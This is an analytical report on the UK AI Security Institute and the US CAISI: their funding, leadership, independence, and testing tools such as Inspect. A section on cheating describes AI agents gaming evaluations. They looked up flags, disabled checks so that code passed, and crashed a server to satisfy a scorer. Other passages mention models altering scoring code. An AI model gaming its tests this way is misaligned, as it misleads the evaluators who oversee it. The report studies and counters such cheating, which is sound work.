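The move could help the institute too, because it brings the staff closer to the prime minister. But the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also gave the department responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service. The department therefore oversees the testing of these models while also encouraging officials to use them. This isn't new, as Ilott's combined job in DSIT shows, and there is no public evidence that it changed a test result. But a very damaging finding about a popular model would be awkward for the institute's own department as well as for the company.

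### Conflicts of interest and moves to other jobs

The clearest example of how the institute has dealt with a financial conflict is Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and nearly $900bn by May 2026. Hogarth told The New York Times that selling was an "expensive" choice but the right one. If he had kept the shares, every favourable finding about an Anthropic model would have been open to suspicion.

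The rules for other staff are less public. The institute's job adverts require background checks and refer applicants to the Civil Service Code, which sets general standards of behaviour. They don't mention shares in AI companies or bar new staff from testing a former employer's models. Such rules may well be in contracts or internal policies, since job adverts don't usually include them. Publishing them would take little effort and would show how the institute handles conflicts of interest in a team it promotes as including alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute also takes people on secondment, who usually remain employed by another organisation. If that organisation were an AI developer, the conflict would be more serious than any created by a past job.

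The best-known recent departures from the institute don't fit the feared revolving door, in which staff leave for AI developers. Ilott and Beaumont went to other government jobs, Leung kept a role at the institute, and the strategist Brigit Goebelbecker joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, in October 2026. But all four were managers, strategists or policy specialists. Developers would be more eager to recruit the researchers who break safeguards and build test software, and these four moves don't show where those researchers go.

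### Research partnerships with developers

The AI Security Institute does research with the companies it tests. On 11 December 2025 it announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that expanded an existing partnership. Its home page still featured the agreement in July 2026. In February 2026 it began working with ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, on the security and social effects of voice AI. Anthropic had promised to "continue to work closely" with the institute in a DSIT (2025) press release about its change of name from "Safety" to "Security".

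According to the job adverts, members of the Model Transparency team work directly with developers' safety staff and help them improve their "alignment evaluation methodology", the way they test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The team also contributes to reviews of safety cases, a company's structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. New recruits might provide "independent analysis of alignment claims before deployment decisions". So a researcher could help a company design a test and later judge the claims the company bases on it.

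How much this matters depends on the kind of test. If the red team finds a way past a model's safeguards and the company fixes the fault, anyone can check the fix by trying the attack again. Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. This cooperation does little harm to the institute's independence, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the company. Alignment tests are harder to check because researchers still disagree about how to measure alignment, and if the institute and the companies use the same method, they may make the same mistake.

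The institute could reduce the danger by using different people for advice and review. It could also publish its memoranda in full, including any clauses on confidentiality or on a company's right to comment before publication. A company could reasonably have a right to check for dangerous details, but the power to delay or veto a finding would seriously limit the institute's independence.

There is little sign that the partnerships have made the institute reluctant to find faults. Five months after the agreement with Google DeepMind, The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. But it is easier to say publicly that every model has gaps than to rank the companies. The newspaper also agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax recipe, so readers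 can't tell which developer's safeguards failed.

### What critics say

When Sunak announced the institute, critics said it might slow innovation or duplicate work that companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The worry about innovation has faded, since the institute can't approve or ban a model. Eastern Eye rejected the worry about duplication by pointing to behaviour the companies hadn't anticipated. Only a comparison with each developer's own results can show whether the institute found it first.

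Today's critics are more likely to call the institute too weak than unnecessary. The New York Times listed the main complaints: it has no regulatory power, it keeps much of its research private, and its staff don't receive information about how developers train their models. The last complaint seems to conflict with the institute's claim to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods and safety measures but withhold the training data and the details of each training run.

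The institute's answer is largely practical. Hogarth has said that government has a role to play in getting the technology right, and Davies says that companies act on what the red team tells them. Leung told the newspaper that governments' slow response to a fast-moving technology kept her up at night. An institute that waited for legal powers before hiring anyone would have missed several generations of models. This was a good reason to start with voluntary access, but it is a weaker reason to rely on it indefinitely.

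Events in 2026 showed that the institute has little control over that access. In April it was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The institute disclosed this in a public letter, though it had no duty to do so. Press reports that month claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

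In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan said he was very confident testing would continue, but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

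## The US centre: small budget, lost directors and a halt to publishing

The US centre tests models from the same companies as the UK institute, but with a fraction of the money. It employs some highly regarded researchers, but in 2026 it lost two directors within three months. That year, White House officials also reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, which would keep the public from seeing what its experts find.

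### Budget and staff

Congress gives the centre $10m a year. The centre is also borrowing $10m over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for updating federal computer systems, so it had about $15m to spend in 2026. The UK institute receives about $88m a year. In July, Transformer included the loan and wrote that the UK institute had "almost six times" the centre's funding. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November counted only the $10m from Congress and put it at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

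The size of the US centre's staff is less certain. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more than three times as many people. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff in June, so if the comparison is of technical staff, the US centre had about 30. That would make it about as small as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. If the comparison is of all employees, the number would be higher. The centre's web page doesn't give a staff count.

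Together, Transformer's ratios mean that the UK institute has up to twice as much money per employee as the US centre. Besides salaries, testing requires a lot of computing time for long agent tasks and repeated attempts. A centre that can't afford it has to run fewer attempts or accept free use of models from the companies it tests.

Pay is also a problem for the centre because its staff are federal employees, and US law caps most federal salaries well below what AI companies pay senior researchers. Unlike the UK institute's job adverts, the US centre's web page has no pay scale, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely the centre can match a rival offer.

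The centre has still attracted strong people. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on getting models to behave as their makers intend, is its head of AI safety. Transformer reported that the centre is widely believed to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, but published results would be better evidence than reputation.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year in the job, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She oversaw the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and her departure left the centre's direction under President Trump unclear.

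In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he lost the post within days. The department told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer, however, reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days after he started, and the Associated Press also reported that the centre's director was hired and then fired within days. It is therefore unclear whether Burns ever formally ran the centre.

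Commerce didn't explain why it changed direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic, and Transformer cited the administration's hostility to the company as part of the reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in June that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). He said this two months after Burns left, so it supports the reports about Burns only indirectly.

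The most likely explanation is that Anthropic, Burns's last employer, had fallen out with the government, and that this mattered more than any general worry about people from AI companies. Christiano's past at OpenAI didn't stop him from being head of AI safety in July. A conflict of interest is another possible reason, because Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors could reasonably have complained. But the centre could have kept Burns out of those tests, and the department didn't cite a conflict of interest.

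If so, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him to test models. This gives other researchers a reason to hesitate before joining the centre. Someone who leaves a developer to work there usually gives up a much higher salary, and a political dispute involving the old employer could now end the new job. Even researchers from companies in favour with the White House face this risk, because that favour can change within months.

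Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department said he would bring "scientific leadership" to the centre. His experience was in managing government research, so the centre would have to rely on its staff for detailed knowledge of frontier models, much as the UK institute does under directors from government and politics.

### Executive Order 14409

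Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary early-access scheme, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the centre with little to do. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the work, and requires them to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and several White House officials.

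Before setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model", the NSA director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. NIST isn't among them, and the order doesn't mention the centre.

The order says advanced AI creates new national security problems that need coordinated action by many agencies. The NSA also knows how real attackers break into networks, and developers cannot train their models on a classified benchmark. These are good arguments for giving the NSA a large role in cyber testing.

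They are weaker arguments for leaving out the centre, which already tested models for hacking ability. Its May 2026 agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the order didn't take away the centre's work on biological and chemical weapons. The centre's web page still lists it as the lead on "unclassified evaluations" in all three areas.

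The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted in July that the order provided no new money and did not settle which organisations should carry out tasks such as building the benchmark. It also warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The White House finalised the scheme in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still not public. In October Reuters reported that the centre plays a role in the scheme. Without the text, the public cannot tell whether the centre tests models or only gives advice.

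### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. The centre would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's summary.

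The reported reason was national security, as officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Asked about the decision, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

The halt to all public reports was much broader than the stated danger requires. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could teach others to do the same, but an institute can remove the dangerous details and still publish its main findings. The UK institute published findings on Mythos itself within a week of the model's announcement. The US halt also lasted longer than the word "pause" suggests. In November, about three months after the White House finalised its testing scheme, the Associated Press still described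 the centre as having stopped publishing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise, but asked the White House to let the agency and the centre work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

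Developers were not publicly asking for a weaker centre, and OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it a week before the news of the halt. But a company can want a well-funded testing partner without wanting that partner to publish criticism, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of what it thought of the public reports.

### The blocked Anthropic models

Within weeks of the halt, a crisis tested how much the centre's knowledge counted. In June the Commerce Department, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made the company block foreign users, Straight Arrow News reported. It lifted the restrictions after about two weeks.

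Transformer reported that the centre itself seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but that these tests had little influence on what happened. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and then held technical meetings with Anthropic. The pressure to reopen access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

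Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gave Commerce a larger role, reporting that its teams led the technical discussions. The cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also took part. The two accounts are compatible, since Commerce is a large department and the centre's staff could have helped run the technical talks while more senior people made the decisions. No law requires anyone in the government or at an AI company to act on the centre's findings.

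The public learned the centre's verdict from Anthropic, the company it had tested. In a statement quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre may well have reached that conclusion, but the statement doesn't include which attacks the researchers tried or how long they spent. Their agreement would be much stronger support for Anthropic's claim if they ran their own attacks than if they only reran the company's tests.

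Anthropic also had a strong incentive to quote praise because it wanted the government to restore access. When an evaluator can't publish, the developer can announce only the good findings. The halt therefore made the centre look more like an endorser of developers' claims, whatever its staff did.

### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement called Fall the "next Director" and, in the Daily Signal's account, did not mention a short term. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later wrote that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The news reports of Fall's departure describe a resignation and do not show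 that anyone forced him out.

Arvind Raman became acting director of the centre while remaining head of NIST, a job he had started on 30 June after serving as dean of engineering at Purdue University. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

The UK institute also had three directors in little more than a year, so turnover alone doesn't show that an institute is in trouble. But each outgoing UK director had a full-time successor. The US centre lost its leader while several more powerful agencies were competing for its work, and its acting head, who also has to manage all of NIST, has little time to defend it.

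### What the centre published after June

The Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but at least two of its assessments came out after the reported halt. In July, the centre and the UK institute jointly published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released publicly on 16 June. In late November, the centre's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news and updates.

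The table lists the model assessments that are best documented. It may miss a few others.

| Model | Developer | Date of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | Late 2024, with the UK institute |
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | Late 2024, with the UK institute |
| DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) | 30 September 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | After 16 June 2026 |
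| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026, with the UK institute |

The Associated Press was right about American models, as far as the public record shows, but too sweeping about Chinese ones. No known assessment from after the halt covers a US developer's model. The reports devoted to American models that were published before June date from the Biden administration, though later reports on Chinese models compared them with American ones.

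One explanation is confidentiality, because the centre tests American models under agreements with their developers, often before release, and its results may contain company secrets. Chinese open-weight models involve no such agreement, and anyone can download them and repeat the tests, so secrecy achieves little. Another explanation is political, because an administration that wants American companies to dominate the market benefits from bad news about Chinese models but not about American ones. The instruction to the centre isn't public, so the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. A general fear of revealing hacking abilities fits the record poorly, because the Kimi K3 assessment was about those abilities.

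The centre's evaluations of Chinese models also became narrower. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter of 13 August to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the latest evaluations no longer contained such findings (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the centre had lost its leaders, removed documents about its testing agreements and been unable to publish assessments.

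The centre had kept most of its results private long before the White House ordered it in June to stop publishing. NIST announced on 5 May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Four of the reports in the table had appeared by then, about one in ten, and most results were still private even if the table misses several. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claimed that the centre had already published more than 40, which is almost certainly a misreading of NIST's announcement. The Congressional Research Service noted that the centre's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't provided for public transparency about the tests.

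The June decision therefore stopped just a few reports, but they were almost the only way for outsiders to judge the centre's skill. The centre could still test models in July, when it worked on Kimi K3 with the UK institute. However, when it tests a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, outsiders cannot compare its findings with the developer's, and those comparisons would best show whether its expertise is independent.

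### The move towards the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters summary, carried by CNA). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

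According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would be around April, when Burns lost the post. If this is right, Cairncross already had the Commerce Department's approval to help run the centre when he told it to stop publishing in June.

The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the arrangement that The Information described, or an early stage of it. The AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

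Some people think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this argument, because the centre had tested a model central to a crisis but most of the decision-makers worked elsewhere. Staff with regular access to Kratsios might at least get their results read in time. The UK institute also offers some encouragement. Its chief technology officer advised the prime minister until September, and according to Transformer, the institute had more influence across government than its American counterpart.

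But the UK institute kept publishing as it moved closer to the prime minister. Critics quoted in the Associated Press report worry that the White House could alter or mute the US centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said that treating model safety as a national security issue also pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights (ABC News). His point is plausible, since the centre's mandate concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign influence.

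The reported order to stop publishing is evidence that officials decide who sees the centre's findings, which is simpler than changing them. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. Closeness to the White House may bring the centre influence, but it would also make it easier for officials to control who sees the findings. By November, this closeness had brought no reported increase in the centre's $10m budget.

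Congress could instead provide more money. In late June the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the centre's funding to $20m and write its duties into law, according to Transformer. Some members wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Even $20m would be less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100m, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

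A firm legal basis would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre, and the stability might help it recruit. It wouldn't necessarily restore the public reports. Congress would probably have to require the centre to publish its main findings, except for classified details, and Transformer's account of the two bills mentions no such requirement. The Science Committee's bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth and the centre's findings could hinder that.

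Meanwhile the White House was reviewing the government's whole approach to AI. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The group had 120 days, until about the end of January 2027, to assess the risks of AI and recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it. Clayton leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and a senior official from the Department of War, but nobody from the Department of Commerce.

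On 23 November Axios reported that Clayton would also temporarily run the White House cyber office, which Cairncross had headed, until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026)). The centre had an acting director, and one of the two White House offices meant to supervise its senior staff now had a temporary head.

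## Test software and test sets built by the institutes

The US centre, several private evaluators and some other governments run tests with Inspect, software that the UK institute wrote and released for free in spring 2024. The institute has since added tools that help testers read the long records that AI agents produce and decide when a test has run long enough. The US centre has built its own test sets and published a study of how models cheat on tests.

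### How Inspect runs a test

The home page for AISI's *Inspect* software lists three main components of a test. A data set contains the tasks and their correct answers, a "solver" gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" marks it. The simplest solver sends the model one question and collects the reply. For agent tasks, the solver is an agent scaffold in which the model repeatedly reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result.

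AISI's *Tutorial* includes a small capture-the-flag test. Suppose that one of its tasks is a scrambled text file with a flag hidden inside. The run would go like this:

1. Inspect reads the task from the data set, which holds the instructions, the scrambled file and the correct flag. The model doesn't see the flag.
2. Inspect starts a sandbox, which is a sealed-off Linux computer simulated in software, and copies the file into it.
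3. The model receives the instructions and two tools, one for system commands and one for Python code. Both work only inside the sandbox. The model opens the file, guesses which code scrambled the text and writes a line of Python to reverse it.
4. Inspect runs the Python and returns the output to the model. If the output is gibberish, the model tries something else.
5. The model submits a flag, and the scorer checks whether the correct one appears in the answer. If it doesn't, the model can try again, up to three submissions in all.
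6. Inspect saves the messages, the commands and the score in a log. It ends any run that goes past 30 messages.

These settings affect the score. A model allowed three submissions in one run can use its earlier work and the feedback that its first answer was wrong, but in three separate runs it has neither. Two testers could therefore give the same model the same task and honestly report different results, and they can use the log to find out why.

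The tester names the model in the command, so the same task can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Mistral, or on an open-weight model on the tester's own machines. A person can also attempt the task in the same environment, for comparison. When a language model marks the answers, it is by default the model under test, so a careful tester has to choose a different one.

### Who uses it

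In June 2026 the UK's AISI reported that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has built its testing platform on top of Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. AISI started it with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, according to *Announcing Inspect Evals* by JJ Allaire, who created Inspect.

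CAISI, the US centre, named Inspect as the framework it uses to run evaluations in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). For that study, it searched records that included runs of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent loop when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

For its July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the centre rebuilt an outside test, ExploitBench, in Inspect. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University based ExploitBench on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

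Rebuilding a test takes more understanding than downloading one, because the staff have to reproduce the environment and the scoring. It also means that every model runs in the same loop under the same limits, but the centre's scores may not be comparable with those from the original version.

There is less evidence that developers use Inspect. The UK institute named private evaluators and governments among Inspect's users, but no developer. Inspect can run a hacking test from Google DeepMind and a science test from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that either company uses the software for its own system cards. If more developers used Inspect, their results would be easier to compare with a government's, but a fault in the software could distort both sets of results in the same way.

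### Models that cheat

In late 2025 the US centre searched its old logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers set it up. They divide it into "solution contamination", where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

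The centre had too many logs for people to read, so it gave them to three language models. Each model received a description of known ways to cheat on the relevant test and, where one existed, the intended solution. It rated its confidence that cheating had occurred on a scale from 1 to 10, and the centre counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had led to a successful result.

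| Test | What models did | Minimum share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found flags or walkthroughs on the internet | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check so that the code passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, private version (attacks on known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

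In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer accepted this as a success. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, but none guessed correctly. CAISI warned that the figures can't be used to rank models, because it had run different models on different tests and its reviewers may have missed some cheating.

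NIST acknowledged that METR had already seen models alter tests or scoring code to raise their scores. The study is still good evidence of expertise because it exposed the centre's own mistakes. Staff had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a file that agents could read, let agents use the internet during software repair tests, and written some unclear instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the remedies. Coding tests now run offline, while hacking tests allow internet access only for installing software and visiting approved sites. The CVE-Bench instructions now warn that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

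The UK institute has the same problem. In July 2026, AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability.

### Reading long records

Reading logs also helps explain low scores. In an early study, AISI analysed 6,390 logs of agents based on nine models attempting 71 private hacking tasks, an average of ten runs per model on each task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a longer account of the study, reports refusals and faulty tools among the problems it found. A model that refuses a task, or whose tool breaks, gets the same zero as a model that lacks the skill to do it. An institute that doesn't read the logs could therefore conclude that a model is safe when the institute's own software was broken.

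The UK institute later released Inspect Scout, a program for searching records of AI agent tests. The US centre, CAISI, also argued in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that AI tools for reading these records can help testers find faults in their tests, particularly as agents take on longer tasks.

Some recent records are too long for anyone to read in full, because a single run can produce millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool built on Inspect Scout that turns such a record into a report. The tool numbers each of the agent's outputs to make a timeline. One set of scanners then extracts facts, such as how many tokens each step used, without calling a model. Another set uses language models to label what the agent was doing, with categories that the testers defined beforehand.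 The report shows both on the timeline and links every label to the passage it is based on.

They tried Transect on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine learning paper from a research brief. The agent launched helper agents 79 times, and the helpers used 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. Transect showed that most of the work went into operations and writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. Someone reading only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

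This was one run, though, and the labels came from language models that can be wrong. Transect records which model gave which label and how far the models agreed. But Pilditch and colleagues point out that models can agree on a wrong label, and that only comparison with a human expert's judgement could show whether a label is correct. Transect also can't make up for having too few runs, a common problem when each one is expensive.

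### Computing resources

An institute needs computing power for the sandboxes in which agents work and for any open-weight model it hosts itself. Closed models run on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The UK institute says it can host the largest open-weight models at "supercomputer-scale". The US centre runs open-weight models on its own cloud-based servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. Neither body's published description of its systems gives the number of chips, so the size of their hardware is hard to compare.

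AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some frontier tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that fixed budgets can make agents, especially the newest ones, look weaker than they are. When the US centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it capped each hacking task at one million tokens, by a weighted count, and each software repair task at half a million. It applied the same caps to every model, which makes the comparison fair, but the results may understate what an attacker could do with a larger budget.

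Larger token budgets are expensive. Suppose the centre gives a model one attempt at each of 285 hacking challenges, the number in its own CTF-Archive set. At DeepSeek's list price of $3.48 per million output tokens, a cap of one million tokens per challenge limits the bill to about $1,000. A cap of 100 million raises the limit to about $99,000, and ten attempts at each challenge raise it to nearly $1m. The real cost would be lower because much of an agent's token use is rereading text, which is billed at a discount, though leading American models cost more per token. This is still a lot to spend on one model and one test for a centre with about $15m to spend in 2026.

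The centre also reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are its prompts, scaffold and token budgets. This is evidence of weaker elicitation, at least on that test, although the centre deserves credit for publishing the shortfall.

The UK institute built optstop to reduce the cost of testing by ending parts of a test once they have produced enough information. Testers usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they run as many on a task that a model always solves as on one where the result is in doubt. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how the tool keeps recalculating a credible interval, the range that contains the model's true success rate with a given probability, 97% by default. It stops when the interval is narrow enough or is hardly shrinking any more.

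For simple pass-or-fail attempts, the width of the interval is roughly 4.34 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points takes about 1,900 attempts if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 360 if it succeeds one time in twenty. The tool's statistical model is more complicated because it combines information across tasks, but it also saves the most attempts when scores are very high or very low.

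Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned attempts. It cut 81% of the attempts on average, ranging from 57% to 97%. The final scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average.

These savings may not carry over to the tests that matter most for safety. The nine settings used question and writing tests, not long agent tasks, where a tester may be able to run only ten attempts and so has few to cut. A dangerous ability may also show up as one success in many attempts, so the program is more cautious when the success rate appears to be below 1%. The lowest rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so they never triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

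### Public tests and held-out tests

Anyone can rerun a public test and look for mistakes in it. This has already helped the US centre, which read logs posted by other testers and learned that they had run SWE-bench Verified offline. Public logs also let outsiders work out how much a loophole in that test had affected leaderboard scores. The loophole let agents see later versions of the code. The centre also planned to adopt repairs that CVE-Bench's developers had published.

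A model may have seen a public test's questions in training or may find the answers online, as with Cybench. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, has also studied how agents can exploit the software that runs public tests, according to R&D World. A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the model got it.

Held-out tests avoid much of this. The UK institute keeps its own hacking tasks private, and the US centre does the same with PortBench, which tests software engineering, and HijackEval, which tests whether outsiders can take over an agent. But readers then have to trust the institute. When DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on tests that included PortBench than on those its maker had chosen, outsiders couldn't tell whether the maker's results were inflated or PortBench measured something different, which is awkward for a US government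 office assessing a Chinese competitor.

A held-out test may also not stay secret. The US centre queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which meant sending its questions outside its own machines. It ran the Chinese models, which were open-weight, on its own servers, where their makers couldn't see the questions. Private tests are therefore safest with open-weight models, because tests of closed models depend on a promise that nobody will keep the questions.

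The US centre has found partial solutions. For GLM-5.2, it first reproduced the developer's published scores on two public tests, which made a faulty set-up a less likely explanation for low scores elsewhere. The centre also said that it had chosen its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, which would prevent it from picking only the unflattering ones. It has suggested that evaluators publish logs from a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret. The two governments could also run each other's private tests, which should be fairly easy because both use Inspect. The public would still have to take the results on trust, but an outside body would have checked them.

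### Good tools and dependence on access

Inspect's wide use is evidence of expertise. Apollo Research and METR test models for a living and could have kept to their own software, so their decision to use Inspect is better evidence than official praise. Their choice mainly shows engineering skill, such as sealing off agents, keeping clear records and making tests repeatable. Eliciting a model's best performance is a different skill, and the US centre's low scores on SWE-bench Verified show that an evaluator can use Inspect and still not manage it. Inspect helps somewhat, because it can run the developers' own coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, inside a sandbox. A tester can then check whether a low score comes from the model or from the standard agent loop.

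The institute also has to keep the people who understand its tools. Allaire was on its technical staff in November 2024, but by June 2026 he had founded a separate organisation, Meridian Labs. The loss is limited, because Meridian Labs helped to write Transect and the institute's own staff have continued to release new tools.

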